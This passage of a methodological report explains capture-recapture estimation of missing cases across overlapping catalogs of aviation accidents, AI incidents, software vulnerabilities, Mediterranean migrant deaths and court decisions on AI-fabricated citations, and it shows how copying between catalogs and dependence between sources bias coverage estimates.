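Trying several values of θ is a reasonable way to allow for two catalogs that rely on the same newspapers, but it doesn't work when one list contains the other. The compiler of a large aviation dataset dropped a planned capture-recapture estimate for this reason in 2026.

*The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) describes a dataset of 279,485 occurrences from 128 data feeds. An occurrence is one aircraft's involvement in an accident or similar event, so a mid-air collision between two planes counts as two. Most of the feeds come from national accident investigators and aviation regulators. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) supplies 61 percent of the source records. Four of the feeds are global compilations, including the Aviation Safety Network (ASN) and the Bureau of Aircraft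 Accidents Archives (B3A), whose compilers work from official reports and press coverage.

The original plan was to treat ASN and B3A as outside lists, count how many of their accidents the corpus contained, and estimate how many accidents all three had missed. But Kolomiiets had since added both lists to the corpus, so the comparison would have been between the corpus and part of its own contents.

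### Why modeling dependence doesn't help

The corpus includes 41,317 records from B3A. If B3A is the second list, all 41,317 of its records are on both lists, and the two-list estimate is 279,485 × 41,317 / 41,317, or 279,485, which is the size of the corpus. The corpus would then appear to contain every aviation accident, and a search that found no similar accident would seem to prove that an accident was the first of its kind.

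Allowing for dependence doesn't change this, because every accident in B3A is also in the corpus. The odds-ratio formula therefore multiplies θ by zero and gives no missing accidents, whatever the value of θ. Kolomiiets makes the same point about log-linear models, the usual way to model dependence among several lists. These models can account for links between separate lists, but they can't make a list independent of a corpus that contains it.

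A researcher could try to separate the lists again, because the corpus records which sources contributed to each occurrence. Comparing the compilations with the official records alone would solve the containment problem, but many entries in the compilations are rewritten from those same official reports, and the researcher would have to find and remove them. ASN lists the sources for each entry but B3A doesn't, and the published dataset doesn't separate entries based on official reports from those based on news. Software also hid some duplicates between ASN and the current NTSB feed before recording each record's source, so the dataset can't show the full overlap.

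A genuine check would need a list that someone had assembled independently of every source in the corpus, and Kolomiiets didn't have one.

### Few shared records, and an incomplete test of the matching

Only 10,757 occurrences, or 3.85 percent, come from more than one source. This is almost no evidence about completeness, because many of the sources could hardly have overlapped. One of the NTSB's feeds covers 1962 to 1981, for example, and another begins in 2008. If the sources could have recorded the same occurrences, such a small overlap would normally suggest that a lot is missing.

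The number of shared records also depends heavily on how records are matched. Merging records that lacked a common identifier raised the number by 42 percent, from 7,558 to 10,757. If the overlap between two lists grew by that much, the two-list estimate would fall by 30 percent.

Some of the proposed matches were wrong. One paired two C-47 transport planes from the same air force that crashed on the same day with the same number of deaths, one in Indiana and the other in Burma. After tightening the rules, Kolomiiets checked a random 60 of the 3,441 automatic merges and found no errors. The 95 percent interval for the error rate still extends to 6.0 percent, or about 205 false merges.

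The check was also not fully independent of the merging rules. In 53 of the 60 pairs, the deciding evidence was a shared aircraft registration and date, which the rules already use. Nobody measured how many true matches the software missed, which Kolomiiets considers the more serious gap.

### How copying changes the estimate

AI catalogs are more likely to copy some of one another's entries than to absorb a whole catalog. Suppose a share q of list B comes from list A, and A's true coverage is c. List A contains all of the copied entries, plus a share c of the rest, so looking up B's entries in A gives:

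apparent coverage of A = q + (1 − q) × c

If half of B comes from A and A's true coverage is 20 percent, A's apparent coverage is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60 percent. If a perfect search of A alone finds no match, the likelihood ratio for novelty then appears to be 2.5, when it should be 1.25.

The ratio doubles when q is 0.5 because A's apparent miss rate is (1 − q) × (1 − c), half the true rate of 1 − c. In general, copying multiplies the likelihood ratio for A by 1 / (1 − q), whatever A's true coverage is.

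| Share of B copied from A | Apparent coverage of A (true coverage 20%) | Apparent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.25 |
| 4% | 23% | 1.30 |
| 25% | 40% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 60% | 2.50 |
| 75% | 80% | 5.00 |
| 90% | 92% | 12.5 |

The error is even larger for a search of both catalogs. Suppose there are 1,000 failures and each list has 200 entries, with 100 of B's copied from A. Of B's other 100 entries, 20 are also in A, so the lists share 120 and the two-list estimate is 200 × 200 / 120, or 333. The lists contain 280 different failures, so their joint coverage appears to be 84 percent when it is 28 percent, and the likelihood ratio appears to be 6.25 instead of 1.4.

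The opposite happens if B's editors skip failures that A already has, perhaps to avoid duplicating work. Let k be the share of such failures that they leave out. The apparent coverage of A becomes:

(1 − k) × c / (1 − k × c)

If A covers 20 percent of failures but B's editors skip half of the failures they find in A, A appears to cover only 11 percent and the likelihood ratio is 1.13. The estimated population rises from 1,000 to 1,800. If they skip everything in A, the lists share nothing and the simple formula can't produce an estimate. Like missed matches, skipping is the safer problem when judging novelty.

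Deliberately filling gaps can have a similar effect. According to the OECD, AIM uses reputable international news outlets, so it is less likely to have the cases that Atherton found in Kosovo's local press. Searches like Atherton's could therefore make both catalogs look less complete in an overlap study.

### Referrals between sources

In epidemiology, a version of copying occurs when one service sends people to another. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call these people "precaptured". In their fishing analogy, a biologist sets aside part of the first catch and adds it to the second. Those fish don't help estimate how many are still in the water.

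Suppose list B has a probability p of finding any given person by itself, and a share g of the people in list A are referred to B regardless of whether B would have found them. The chance that someone in A also appears in B is then:

p + g × (1 − p)

The chance is still p for people outside A. Here g is a share of list A, whereas q in the copying formula is a share of list B.

Jones and colleagues use records of people in England with problem opiate or crack cocaine use in the year to March 2010. Of these people, 9,831 had an arrest for drug possession, 37,888 were on probation and 2,217 were on both lists. The estimate from these two lists is about 168,000 people, which is impossible because the two lists and a third, of people in drug treatment, together contained 192,551. An arrest can lead to probation, and someone who commits one crime is more likely to commit another, so the overlap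 is much larger than it would be by chance.

With all three lists, four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rules for choosing a model would have led to the highest total, which implies that 2.7 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used these drugs, a share experts considered infeasible.

Knowing how the referrals work can solve the problem. Jones and colleagues simulated a population of 200,000 with referrals between the lists. The same four kinds of model gave totals from about 153,000 to 877,000, and none of their 95 percent intervals included the true figure. A model written to match the referrals gave 199,800.

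Their main advice is to choose sources without complicated links between them. If that isn't possible, they recommend recording who referred each person and when the person appeared on each list, then removing likely referrals before the analysis.

How to remove referred cases depends on the order of events. Suppose there are 1,000 people and list A has 200 of them. A's staff refer 60 of those to list B, and B's staff then find 10 percent of everyone else. B now has 154 people, made up of the 60 referred, 14 others from A and 80 who aren't in A. The lists share 74 people, so the two-list estimate is 200 × 154 / 74, or about 416.

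Deleting the 60 from B alone raises the estimate to 200 × 94 / 14, or 1,343, which is too high because B would have found about six of them anyway. Removing the 60 from both lists is better. The estimate for everyone else is then 140 × 94 / 14, or 940, and adding the 60 back gives the correct total of 1,000. This works if the referred people were neither easier nor harder for B to find than the rest of A.

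If B had first done its own search and then added only the people it had missed, deleting those people from B alone would have been enough. So for catalogs, it matters whether editors copy entries before or after they search for failures themselves.

### Which AI catalogs draw on one another

The MIT tracker has the same problem as the aviation corpus. All of its incidents (1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*) come from the AIID, so a two-list estimate would equal the size of the AIID.

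The AIID and AIAAIC have been connected from the start. In the paper that introduced the AIID, McGregor thanks Charlie Pownall, the founder of AIAAIC, for collecting incidents. According to the AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology*, the database began with links that Roman Yampolskiy and Catherine Olsson had assembled. A research assistant used these links to choose search terms, then read promising results from the first three pages of Google.

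Direct copying between AIAAIC and AIID seems modest. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC was credited with submitting about 4 percent of AIID incidents. If those submissions were the only link and AIAAIC's true coverage were 20 percent, its apparent coverage would be 23 percent and the likelihood ratio would rise only from 1.25 to 1.30. But a credit shows only who submitted an incident, so it would miss cases where an AIID contributor read about a failure on AIAAIC and then submitted the original news article.

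AIM doesn't appear to take entries from either catalog. Its incidents come from its news provider, Event Registry, although the OECD is developing a way for the public to submit incidents and hopes to add court rulings. The main concern with AIM is still that it probably shares news sources with the AIID.

A newer catalog is linked more directly to other incident databases. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of failures and security weaknesses involving AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as running code. They searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, and relied on AIID summaries for some records of events outside the English-speaking world. They merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidates but warn that these duplicates can't show how many events went undisclosed. They are right, because their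 sources overlap and aren't random samples.

Copying between catalogs may become more common, because the AI Incident Database's maintainers say they are changing its software so that countries, regulators and companies can share incident data. Sharing would help people find past failures, but overlap could no longer be used to measure coverage unless each shared entry recorded where it came from.

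### A provenance check

Researchers should find out where the entries came from before counting any overlap. The AIID contains much of this information, including the submitter and the address of each report.

1. Read how each catalog finds its entries. If one imports the other in full, look for a different list.
2. For each match, check the submitter, links and editor's notes for any mention of the other catalog. The AI Incident Database also publishes a leaderboard of its top submitters, which can show whether another catalog's staff contribute regularly.
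3. Compare the dates when the two catalogs added the failure, since the later entry is the only one that could be a copy. The AIID records when someone downloaded each report, which is a better guide than the date of the incident or the article.
4. Compare the articles. An identical link to an obscure blog, or the same factual mistake, suggests copying. A shared link to a major newspaper is weaker evidence. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, prefer the earliest reliable source without a paywall, so two careful editors could easily choose the same article.
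5. Look for a third list that supplied both catalogs, such as an early collection of links or a research paper with a long appendix of incidents.
6. Label each match as copied, found separately or unclear, and calculate the estimate twice, treating the unclear matches first as separate finds and then as copies.

In the worked example, two catalogs with 300 and 200 entries share 60. Suppose the check shows that the second catalog's editors copied 20 of these to fill gaps after their own search, and that they may have copied another 10. Removing the 20 from the second list gives an estimate of 300 × 180 / 40, or 1,350 failures. Removing all 30 gives 300 × 170 / 30, or 1,700. Joint coverage falls from 44 percent to 33 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.5 and 1.3.

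The check can't remove dependence that comes from using the same newspapers, because two editors who separately find the same article haven't copied each other. The researcher can roughly gauge this dependence by comparing the outlets the catalogs cite, and the AIID has a page that counts reports by outlet. The estimate will still need a range for θ.

### Two vulnerability databases with a common source

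Software security has a real example of two catalogs with the same upstream source. In *Tracking Patches for Open Source Software Vulnerabilities*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the databases of two security companies, Veracode and Snyk, as of April 2020. They counted vulnerabilities with an identifier from CVE, the public list that partly inspired the AIID. Veracode's database had 8,630, Snyk's had 5,858, and 4,418 were in both.

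The two-list estimate is 8,630 × 5,858 / 4,418, or about 11,443 vulnerabilities. The databases contain 10,070 between them, so their joint coverage appears to be 88 percent, with a likelihood ratio of 8.3. The large overlap also makes the estimate look precise, with a 95 percent interval of about 11,330 to 11,560.

But Xu and colleagues explain that companies like these use the CVE list and the US National Vulnerability Database as their main sources. So at best the estimate gives the number of open-source vulnerabilities in those public lists, and it can't include any that never received a CVE number. If half of all known open-source vulnerabilities lacked one, joint coverage would be 44 percent and the likelihood ratio would be 1.8.

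The estimate could be too low even for vulnerabilities with a CVE number, because both companies have reason to concentrate on widely used software. But researchers don't need overlap to count these vulnerabilities, because the CVE list is public and they could count its entries for open-source software directly. CVE numbers also make matching easy, though only for vulnerabilities that have already passed through the common source.

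The study's data on patches, the code changes that fix vulnerabilities, allow a rough test of the two-list estimate. Veracode listed patches for 3,607 vulnerabilities and Snyk for 2,412, and both listed them for 1,417. The formula implies that another 1,538 vulnerabilities in the databases had patches that neither company listed.

Xu and colleagues ran a search tool on the 5,468 vulnerabilities for which neither company listed a patch. It returned patches for 51.5 percent of them, or about 2,800. In a sample, 89 percent of the returned patches were correct, so probably at least 2,500 of these vulnerabilities have patches, well above the formula's estimate of 1,538. The most likely explanation is that both companies had found the patches that were easiest to find.

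## Migrant deaths in the Mediterranean: what three or more lists can and cannot fix

The counts from Veracode and Snyk alone could not show that both companies had probably found the easiest patches. A third list can reveal some of this dependence, because researchers can check whether the first two lists overlap more among the cases in the third than chance would predict. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Gregor Zens and Zoe Sigman use four lists to estimate how many people died on the sea route from North Africa to Italy and Malta.

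### Four lists from one database

Their data come from the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's International Organization for Migration (IOM). From February 2014 to December 2025, it lists 1,562 deadly incidents on the route, in which 25,712 people died or went missing and presumably drowned.

The database gives the sources for each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources into four types and treated each type as a list. An incident sourced to "IOM Libya, Lana News", for example, went on both the UN list and the media list. The UN list, which includes other intergovernmental bodies, has 72 percent of the incidents, the media list 30 percent, the list of non-governmental organizations (NGOs) 17 percent and the government list 11 percent.

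One team at the IOM collected all the reports, so these aren't separate catalogs. The estimate therefore covers incidents that the IOM's database missed but leaves out deaths outside its scope, such as those in detention centers.

As a check, Zens and Sigman also merged the UN and NGO lists, which gives three lists and seven counts:

| UN or NGO | Government | Media | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
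| Yes | No | No | 977 |
| No | Yes | No | 35 |
| No | No | Yes | 236 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 170 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 33 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 35 |
| No | No | No | Unknown |

If the lists were independent, any two of them should give about the same estimate. The government and media lists give 1,248 incidents, the UN/NGO and government lists give 2,029, and the UN/NGO and media lists give 2,909. The lowest estimate is impossible because the database already contains 1,562 incidents.

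The government and media lists probably overlap so much because journalists use government press releases. The highest estimate may partly reflect changes in the lists over time. The media list was the strongest in 2014 and 2015, when the UN list contributed little, but this later reversed. Combining all the years makes incidents on one of these two lists look less likely to be on the other, which raises the estimate. Zens and Sigman's preferred analysis therefore divides the period into 24 summers and winters.

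### Log-linear models

A log-linear model is the usual way to allow for dependence among three or more lists. With three lists, it treats the logarithm of each expected count of incidents in the table as the sum of a baseline, a term for each list that contains those incidents, a term for each pair of those lists, and a further term if the incidents are in all three. The pair terms represent dependence between two lists.

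With three lists, there are eight terms but only seven known counts. Researchers usually drop the last term, the three-way interaction. They are then assuming that the dependence between any two lists is the same for cases on the third list as for cases missing from it.

The estimate follows from that assumption. Write n110 for the number of failures in the first two lists but not the third, n001 for those only in the third, and so on. Among failures in the third list, the odds ratio between the first two lists is:

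(n111 × n001) / (n101 × n011)

Among failures outside the third list, it is:

(n110 × missing) / (n100 × n010)

Setting the two equal and solving for the missing number gives:

missing = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011)

For the migrant data, this is (35 × 977 × 35 × 236) / (76 × 170 × 33), or about 662 missing incidents. That brings the total to about 2,224, and the database has 70 percent of them.

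Lum and Ball had to borrow the odds ratio, θ, from other countries, but here the media list provides a value. Among incidents that the media reported, the odds ratio between the UN/NGO and government lists is 1.47, and the model applies the same value to incidents that the media missed. If the true value for those incidents were twice as high, there would be about 1,325 missing incidents instead of 662.

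Using the original four lists and dropping only the four-way interaction gives an estimate of 384. But this estimate depends on some tiny counts. Only one incident was on the UN, government and NGO lists but not the media list, and if there had been two, the estimate would have doubled to 768. More lists allow for more kinds of dependence, but they also spread the same incidents over more cells.

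### When a third list overcorrects

The assumption about the three-way interaction can fail badly when some failures are much more newsworthy than others. In the earlier example of 100 newsworthy and 900 minor failures, each list had a 90 percent chance of including each newsworthy failure and a 5 percent chance of including each minor one. Two lists gave an estimate of 219 failures when there were 1,000.

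Suppose a researcher adds a third list with the same capture probabilities. On average, 73 failures will be in all three lists, about 10.2 in each pair of lists but not the third, and about 41.5 in each list alone. The formula then gives about 4,870 missing failures, more than six times the true number of 772, whereas the two-list estimate was far too low.

The reason is that the third list contains both newsworthy and minor failures, so the other two lists appear strongly dependent within it, with an odds ratio of about 29. Nearly all the failures outside it are minor, and the odds ratio there is only 4.6, but the formula uses 29 for both groups.

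An overestimate is again the safer mistake for judging novelty, but a researcher can't count on the error going in that direction.

### Latent classes

A latent-class model is designed to account for unequal capture. It assumes that the population consists of several hidden groups, or classes, and that the lists are independent within each one. In the example, the classes would be newsworthy and minor failures. The researcher doesn't have to label any failure, because the model estimates the classes from how often failures appear on each combination of lists.

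For each class, the model estimates the chance that each list includes a failure. If four lists include 60, 10, 20 and 30 percent of a class, all four miss 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 20 percent of it. Adding up the missing failures in every class gives the total number missing.

Zens and Sigman extend this model in two ways. First, each class has its own distribution of deaths per incident, so the model can estimate how many people died in incidents that nobody recorded. Second, the classes' shares vary by season, though the classes themselves stay the same throughout the period. One class might consist of small rubber boats that sink far from any witness, and it might become more common in some years. The model allows up to 100 classes but favors only a few.

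The results are 95 percent credible intervals, which have a 95 percent chance of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right:

| | Recorded | Estimated total (95% interval) | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly incidents | 1,562 | 2,170 to 2,952 | 53 to 72% |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 31,922 to 41,413 | 62 to 81% |

The database covers deaths better than incidents because large incidents are more likely to be in it. The chance of inclusion rises from just over 60 percent for incidents with few deaths to about 75 percent for larger ones. In a failure catalog with the same coverage of incidents, an empty search would give a likelihood ratio of 2.1 to 3.6 in favor of the failure being new.

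Zens and Sigman got similar results from most of the other versions they tried, which used three to five lists and different ways of dividing the period, and from 243 combinations of starting assumptions. This is reassuring about those choices, but all the versions use the same database and assume that the lists are independent within each class.

Zens and Sigman warn that the lists may still depend on each other within a class. If newspapers repeat what a coast guard tells them about incidents of every kind, the lists will overlap too much in every class and the estimate will be too low. In their simulations, the intervals contained the true number of missing incidents about 95 percent of the time, as they should, but the simulated lists were always independent within each class, so this problem wasn't tested.

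Zens and Sigman's other main warning is that the IOM's team may not have recorded every source. If the team learned of an incident from the UN, for example, it may not have added a later newspaper report. Zens and Sigman expect this to make the estimate of missing incidents too low, but the simple formulas imply that it would make the estimate too high. If the three-list table lost the media label from 20 percent of the incidents that also had another source, the estimate would rise from 662 to about 930, because many incidents that were really on two lists would appear on only one.

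### Chao's lower bound

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a simpler approach in 1987, which estimates the minimum number of missing failures. It uses only f1, the number of failures in exactly one list, and f2, the number in exactly two. If many failures are in one list and few are in two, most failures are hard to find, and many have probably escaped every list. The formula for T lists is:

missing ≥ (T − 1) / T × f1² / (2 × f2)

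With many lists, the first fraction is close to 1 and researchers often leave it out. The formula gives the expected number of missing failures if all failures are equally easy to find, but underestimates it if some are harder to find. This is because failures that are nearly impossible to find add to the missing total but hardly affect f1 or f2.

In the example with three lists, f1 is about 124.5 and f2 is about 30.7, so at least 168 failures are missing. This bound is correct but far below the true number, 772. It also implies that the likelihood ratio for novelty is at most 2.4, and the true ratio is 1.3.

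However, the bound assumes that the lists are independent for any given failure and that each list is equally likely to include it. Zens and Sigman simulated four independent lists that included between 10 and 40 percent of incidents. Without the first fraction, the formula overestimated the missing incidents by 67 percent on average. Including it would reduce the error to about 25 percent, but the result would still be too high to serve as a lower bound. For the real migrant data, with four lists of very different sizes, the full formula gives a minimum of 1,337 missing incidents, while the middle of Zens and Sigman's estimates is about 920.

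With two lists, the bound never gives fewer missing failures than the ordinary two-list estimate. In the worked example of 300 and 200 entries, it gives 602 missing failures instead of 560. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* uses both the bound and Chapman's formula to compare laboratory results with official notifications, but neither formula is an independent check on the other.

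### Why the data can't settle the question

Researchers often choose between models by how well each one fits the known counts. Those counts include only failures that are in at least one list, so two models can fit them equally well and still imply very different numbers of missing failures.

*Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that even very large samples may not solve this problem. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example in which biologists try to catch animals on five occasions and some animals are easier to catch than others. Two common mathematical curves could describe this variation. Both predict that about 38 percent of the animals caught will be caught once, 23 percent twice, and so on, and their predictions differ by only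 about 0.1 percentage points. But for every 100 animals caught, one curve implies that 83 others were never caught and the other implies 156. If the animals were AI failures and the occasions were catalogs, the likelihood ratio for novelty would be 2.2 under the first curve and 1.6 under the second.

The problem remains even when no animal is almost impossible to catch. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught at some point in six attempts. Two different patterns of variation in the chance of capture predict exactly the same data, but one implies 22 missing animals for every 100 caught and the other implies 15.

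*On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (Mao, 2008) summarizes the debate that followed. Other statisticians worked out when a single family of curves gives only one answer, and Link replied that different families can still give different answers. A researcher therefore needs a reason from outside the counts to choose one family over another.

The same problem affects log-linear models. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues had four lists of civilians killed in Kosovo, with 4,400 names in all. Assuming two lists were independent gave the estimated total of 9,691 mentioned earlier. Dropping the four-way interaction instead gave 16,941, with a 95 percent interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Both models match all 15 known counts exactly, so no test of fit could distinguish them.

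They preferred the first assumption because they could defend it from what they knew about how the interviewers had worked. The second is hard even to put into words. With three lists, it means the dependence between two of them is the same inside and outside the third. With four, it means certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and few people could judge whether that is true of civilian deaths or AI failures.

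Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues proved that the counts determine the total in a standard latent-class model only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes. Three lists can therefore support only one class, which is the same as assuming that the lists are independent, and four can support two. Zens and Sigman's model allows many more classes. It also uses death counts and dates, which the proof doesn't cover, but they acknowledge that it may have the same problem.

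### Should anyone use these estimates?

Epidemiologists have argued about this since at least the 1990s. *The applications of capture-recapture models to epidemiological data* cites several critical papers. In one from 1999, Richard Cormack, who had helped develop capture-recapture models for animals, used a measles epidemic to illustrate problems with the method.

A biologist can set traps so that the samples are roughly independent, but an epidemiologist usually must use records that hospitals, doctors and the police created for other reasons. One record often leads to another, and serious cases tend to appear in all of the sources. AI failure catalogs are more like these records than like trap samples.

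The epidemiologists Ernest Hook and Ronald Regal used the method but urged caution. One concern was the habit of simplifying log-linear models by dropping some of the pair terms, which makes the estimate less variable. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues, citing their work, say the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong if the simpler model is false. Researchers with three lists also don't have to make the standard assumption that there is no three-way interaction. In a study of spina bifida in upstate New York, Regal and Hook thought it more plausible that two of their three lists were independent.

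Tilling (2001) points out in *Capture-recapture methods* that the usual alternative to these methods also relies on an assumption, because researchers who treat a carefully compiled disease register as complete are in effect estimating that it missed nobody. A World Health Organization project on heart disease and stroke used criteria such as the share of deaths outside hospital to decide whether its centers were equally complete. There was no evidence that the criteria worked, and the project didn't estimate how many cases the centers had missed. Tilling thinks researchers should estimate how many cases their registers miss.

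This is a good argument against treating an empty search of the AI catalogs as proof that a failure is new, because doing so assumes the catalogs are complete. It is a weaker argument for publishing any particular total, because a researcher can instead say that coverage is unknown or give only an upper limit.

Defenders of the method have also tried to make its assumptions more believable, for example by using covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as a patient's age or a failure's severity. The lists then have to be independent only among cases with the same characteristics. This is stratification again, and it runs into the same shortage of data. *Incidence of bacterial meningitis (2001–2005) in Lazio, Italy* describes log-linear models that used one characteristic at a time to avoid nearly empty tables, so they couldn't show how the characteristics interacted.

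Newer methods can handle many characteristics at once. *drpop* (2021) describes software that estimates, for recorded cases with given characteristics, the share in the first list (a), the share in the second (b) and the share in both (d). If the lists are independent for such cases, joint coverage is d / (a × b). In the worked example, 68 percent of the 440 recorded failures are in the first list, 45 percent are in the second and 14 percent are in both. The unrounded shares give the same 44 percent as before.

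The software's estimator is "doubly robust", meaning roughly that errors in the fitted shares are multiplied, so two errors of 10 percent would leave an error of around 1 percent. This protects against a poor model of the recorded characteristics but not against a missing characteristic. If both catalogs include the same minor failures because bystanders filmed them, and neither catalog records whether a video exists, the estimate will still be too low. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) extends log-linear models to many lists and characteristics, and stresses the need for assumptions that users can interpret.

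Another response is to estimate only the part of the population whose capture probability is above some threshold, as Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) propose in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*. In their simulations, this gave much smaller errors than estimating the whole population. For AI, this might mean estimating how many failures had at least a 5 percent chance of entering a catalog. A team could use the result for a type of failure whose earlier cases would probably have attracted some attention, but not for one that companies could easily have kept quiet.

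*Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one common kind of estimate approaches a lower bound on the undetected share as the data grow. So the data can support a minimum for the total even when they can't determine the total itself.

The sensitivity analysis that Lum and Ball used for two lists also works for three. In the migrant data, suppose the odds ratio between the UN/NGO and government lists is half to twice as high among incidents the media missed as among those it reported. The number of missing incidents could then range from 331 to 1,325, with the likelihood ratio falling from 5.7 to 2.2 as that number rises. Reporting this range is more honest than giving a single figure of 3.4, but the choice of "half to twice" still has to be justified.

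The critics are right that a good fit can't justify an estimate, but ignoring the missing cases is worse, as Tilling argues. A range with a stated assumption is enough for judging novelty if every value in the range leads to the same decision. If the decision changes within the range, the team needs better evidence about how the lists were compiled, which it can't get from a more complicated model.

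### What three AI catalogs would have to record

To fit a three-list model to the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, a researcher would first need seven counts, one for each combination of catalogs in which an incident can appear. Allmendinger and colleagues' merged total of 9,001 incidents is the sum of those counts. Anyone could calculate the individual counts if the merged dataset had three columns showing which catalogs contained each incident.

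The smallest counts affect the estimate most. If only three incidents were in the AIID and AIM but not in AIAAIC, finding a fourth would cut the estimate of missing incidents by a quarter. The researcher should therefore check the matches in the smallest groups by hand and identify copied entries before counting.

All three catalogs would also need to record when and where each incident happened, what kind of AI system was involved, how serious the harm was and whether there was a video or a lawsuit. They would need a common severity scale that measures harm to people. The catalogs should all have been active for the whole period, because an incident can't enter a catalog that doesn't exist yet.

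The standard assumption is that the dependence between the AIID and AIAAIC is the same for incidents in AIM as for incidents outside it. Even with perfect records, this would be hard to defend. AIM monitors major news outlets, so the incidents it lacks are probably more obscure, and the other two catalogs may find those in quite different ways. A list of court cases or reports to a regulator would be a more useful third list than another collection of news stories.

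A researcher could instead follow Zens and Sigman and divide the AIID's own sources into news reports, legal filings, company statements and social media posts. Nobody would then have to match records between catalogs to estimate how many incidents the AIID missed. But the AIID's editors would have to record every type of source that reported an incident, and note which types they had searched without success. At present, if an entry lists only one news article, there may be no court case, or nobody may have looked for one.

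Zens and Sigman suggest addressing the same problem in the migrant data by auditing the sources for individual incidents. A researcher could pick 100 AIID incidents at random and search for all four types of source for each. If 30 of the incidents had a legal filing but the AIID listed one for only 15, the researcher would know that about half of the legal labels were missing and could correct the counts before fitting a model.

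## Fabricated citations in court filings: using a random sample as the second list

An audit of 100 AIID incidents could correct their source labels but not reveal incidents the AIID lacks. To find those, a researcher has to sample from a list of every occasion when a failure could have happened, including those where nobody noticed one. Courts have something close to such a list because they log the documents people file in each lawsuit.

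The failure to look for is a fabricated citation, a reference to a court decision that doesn't exist. In the best-known example, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. He includes a decision if it discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and the court found or implied that someone relied on made-up content. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. He makes some exceptions, such as a Kansas case from January 2026 in which the court didn't establish whether the brief contained fabrications, but his own checking software found at least two.

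*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database had 2,203 cases on October 19, 2026, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 cases, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support, so the database covers more than invented authorities.

The database keeps gaining older cases. A copy from late January 2026 had 912 cases, at least 49 of them from that month. By October the database had 939 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added at least 76 older ones in the meantime. The entries seem to contain few errors. A researcher writing for Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, checked 117 US entries in 2025 and found one duplicate and two that listed a lawyer for a litigant who had none.

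A fabrication enters the database only if someone notices the fake citation, a court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin or a contributor finds that decision. Opposing lawyers often spot the fakes and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, but many opposing lawyers presumably never check the citations.

Other lists of decisions can't show how many fabrications the courts missed, because those fabrications have no chance of being on any of them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives early June counts of US decisions from three lists: 1,058 in Charlotin's database, 889 with a warning label on the legal research service Lexis and 797 with one on its rival Westlaw. Comparing these lists could only show how many decisions on the subject Charlotin has missed.

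Even some court decisions are hard to find. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. Only about 340 of the 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database came from state courts.

### What the Princeton study measured

In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson studied whether software could find the fabrications that people miss. They identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations by merging their own list of cases with Charlotin's. They may well have found some that Charlotin lacked, but they don't report how many. They also didn't draw a random sample of filings, so their work doesn't give a coverage figure.

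Instead, they tested detection on filings with known errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 summaries of court rulings written by language models, most of them wrong. The best of the five models they tested, GPT-5, could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps per excerpt. It found 82.8 percent of the errors overall, but the rate varied greatly by type:

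| Type of error | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The name and the citation belong to different cases | 97.1% |
| The ruling doesn't support the point | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Page numbers were difficult because free databases often lack the official ones. Only 47.6 percent of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need access to the court records.

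Without a random sample, Charlotin's database could cover almost any share of the cases with fabricated citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, cite a figure of 633,000 civil cases pending in federal courts in 2025. If 1 percent of those contained a fabricated citation, there would be 6,330 such cases. The database had about 720 federal cases in June 2026, so it would cover at most 11 percent of them, and the likelihood ratio for novelty would be at most 1.13. If 10 percent contained one, the database would cover about 1 percent, and the ratio would be about 1.01.

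### The anchor stream design

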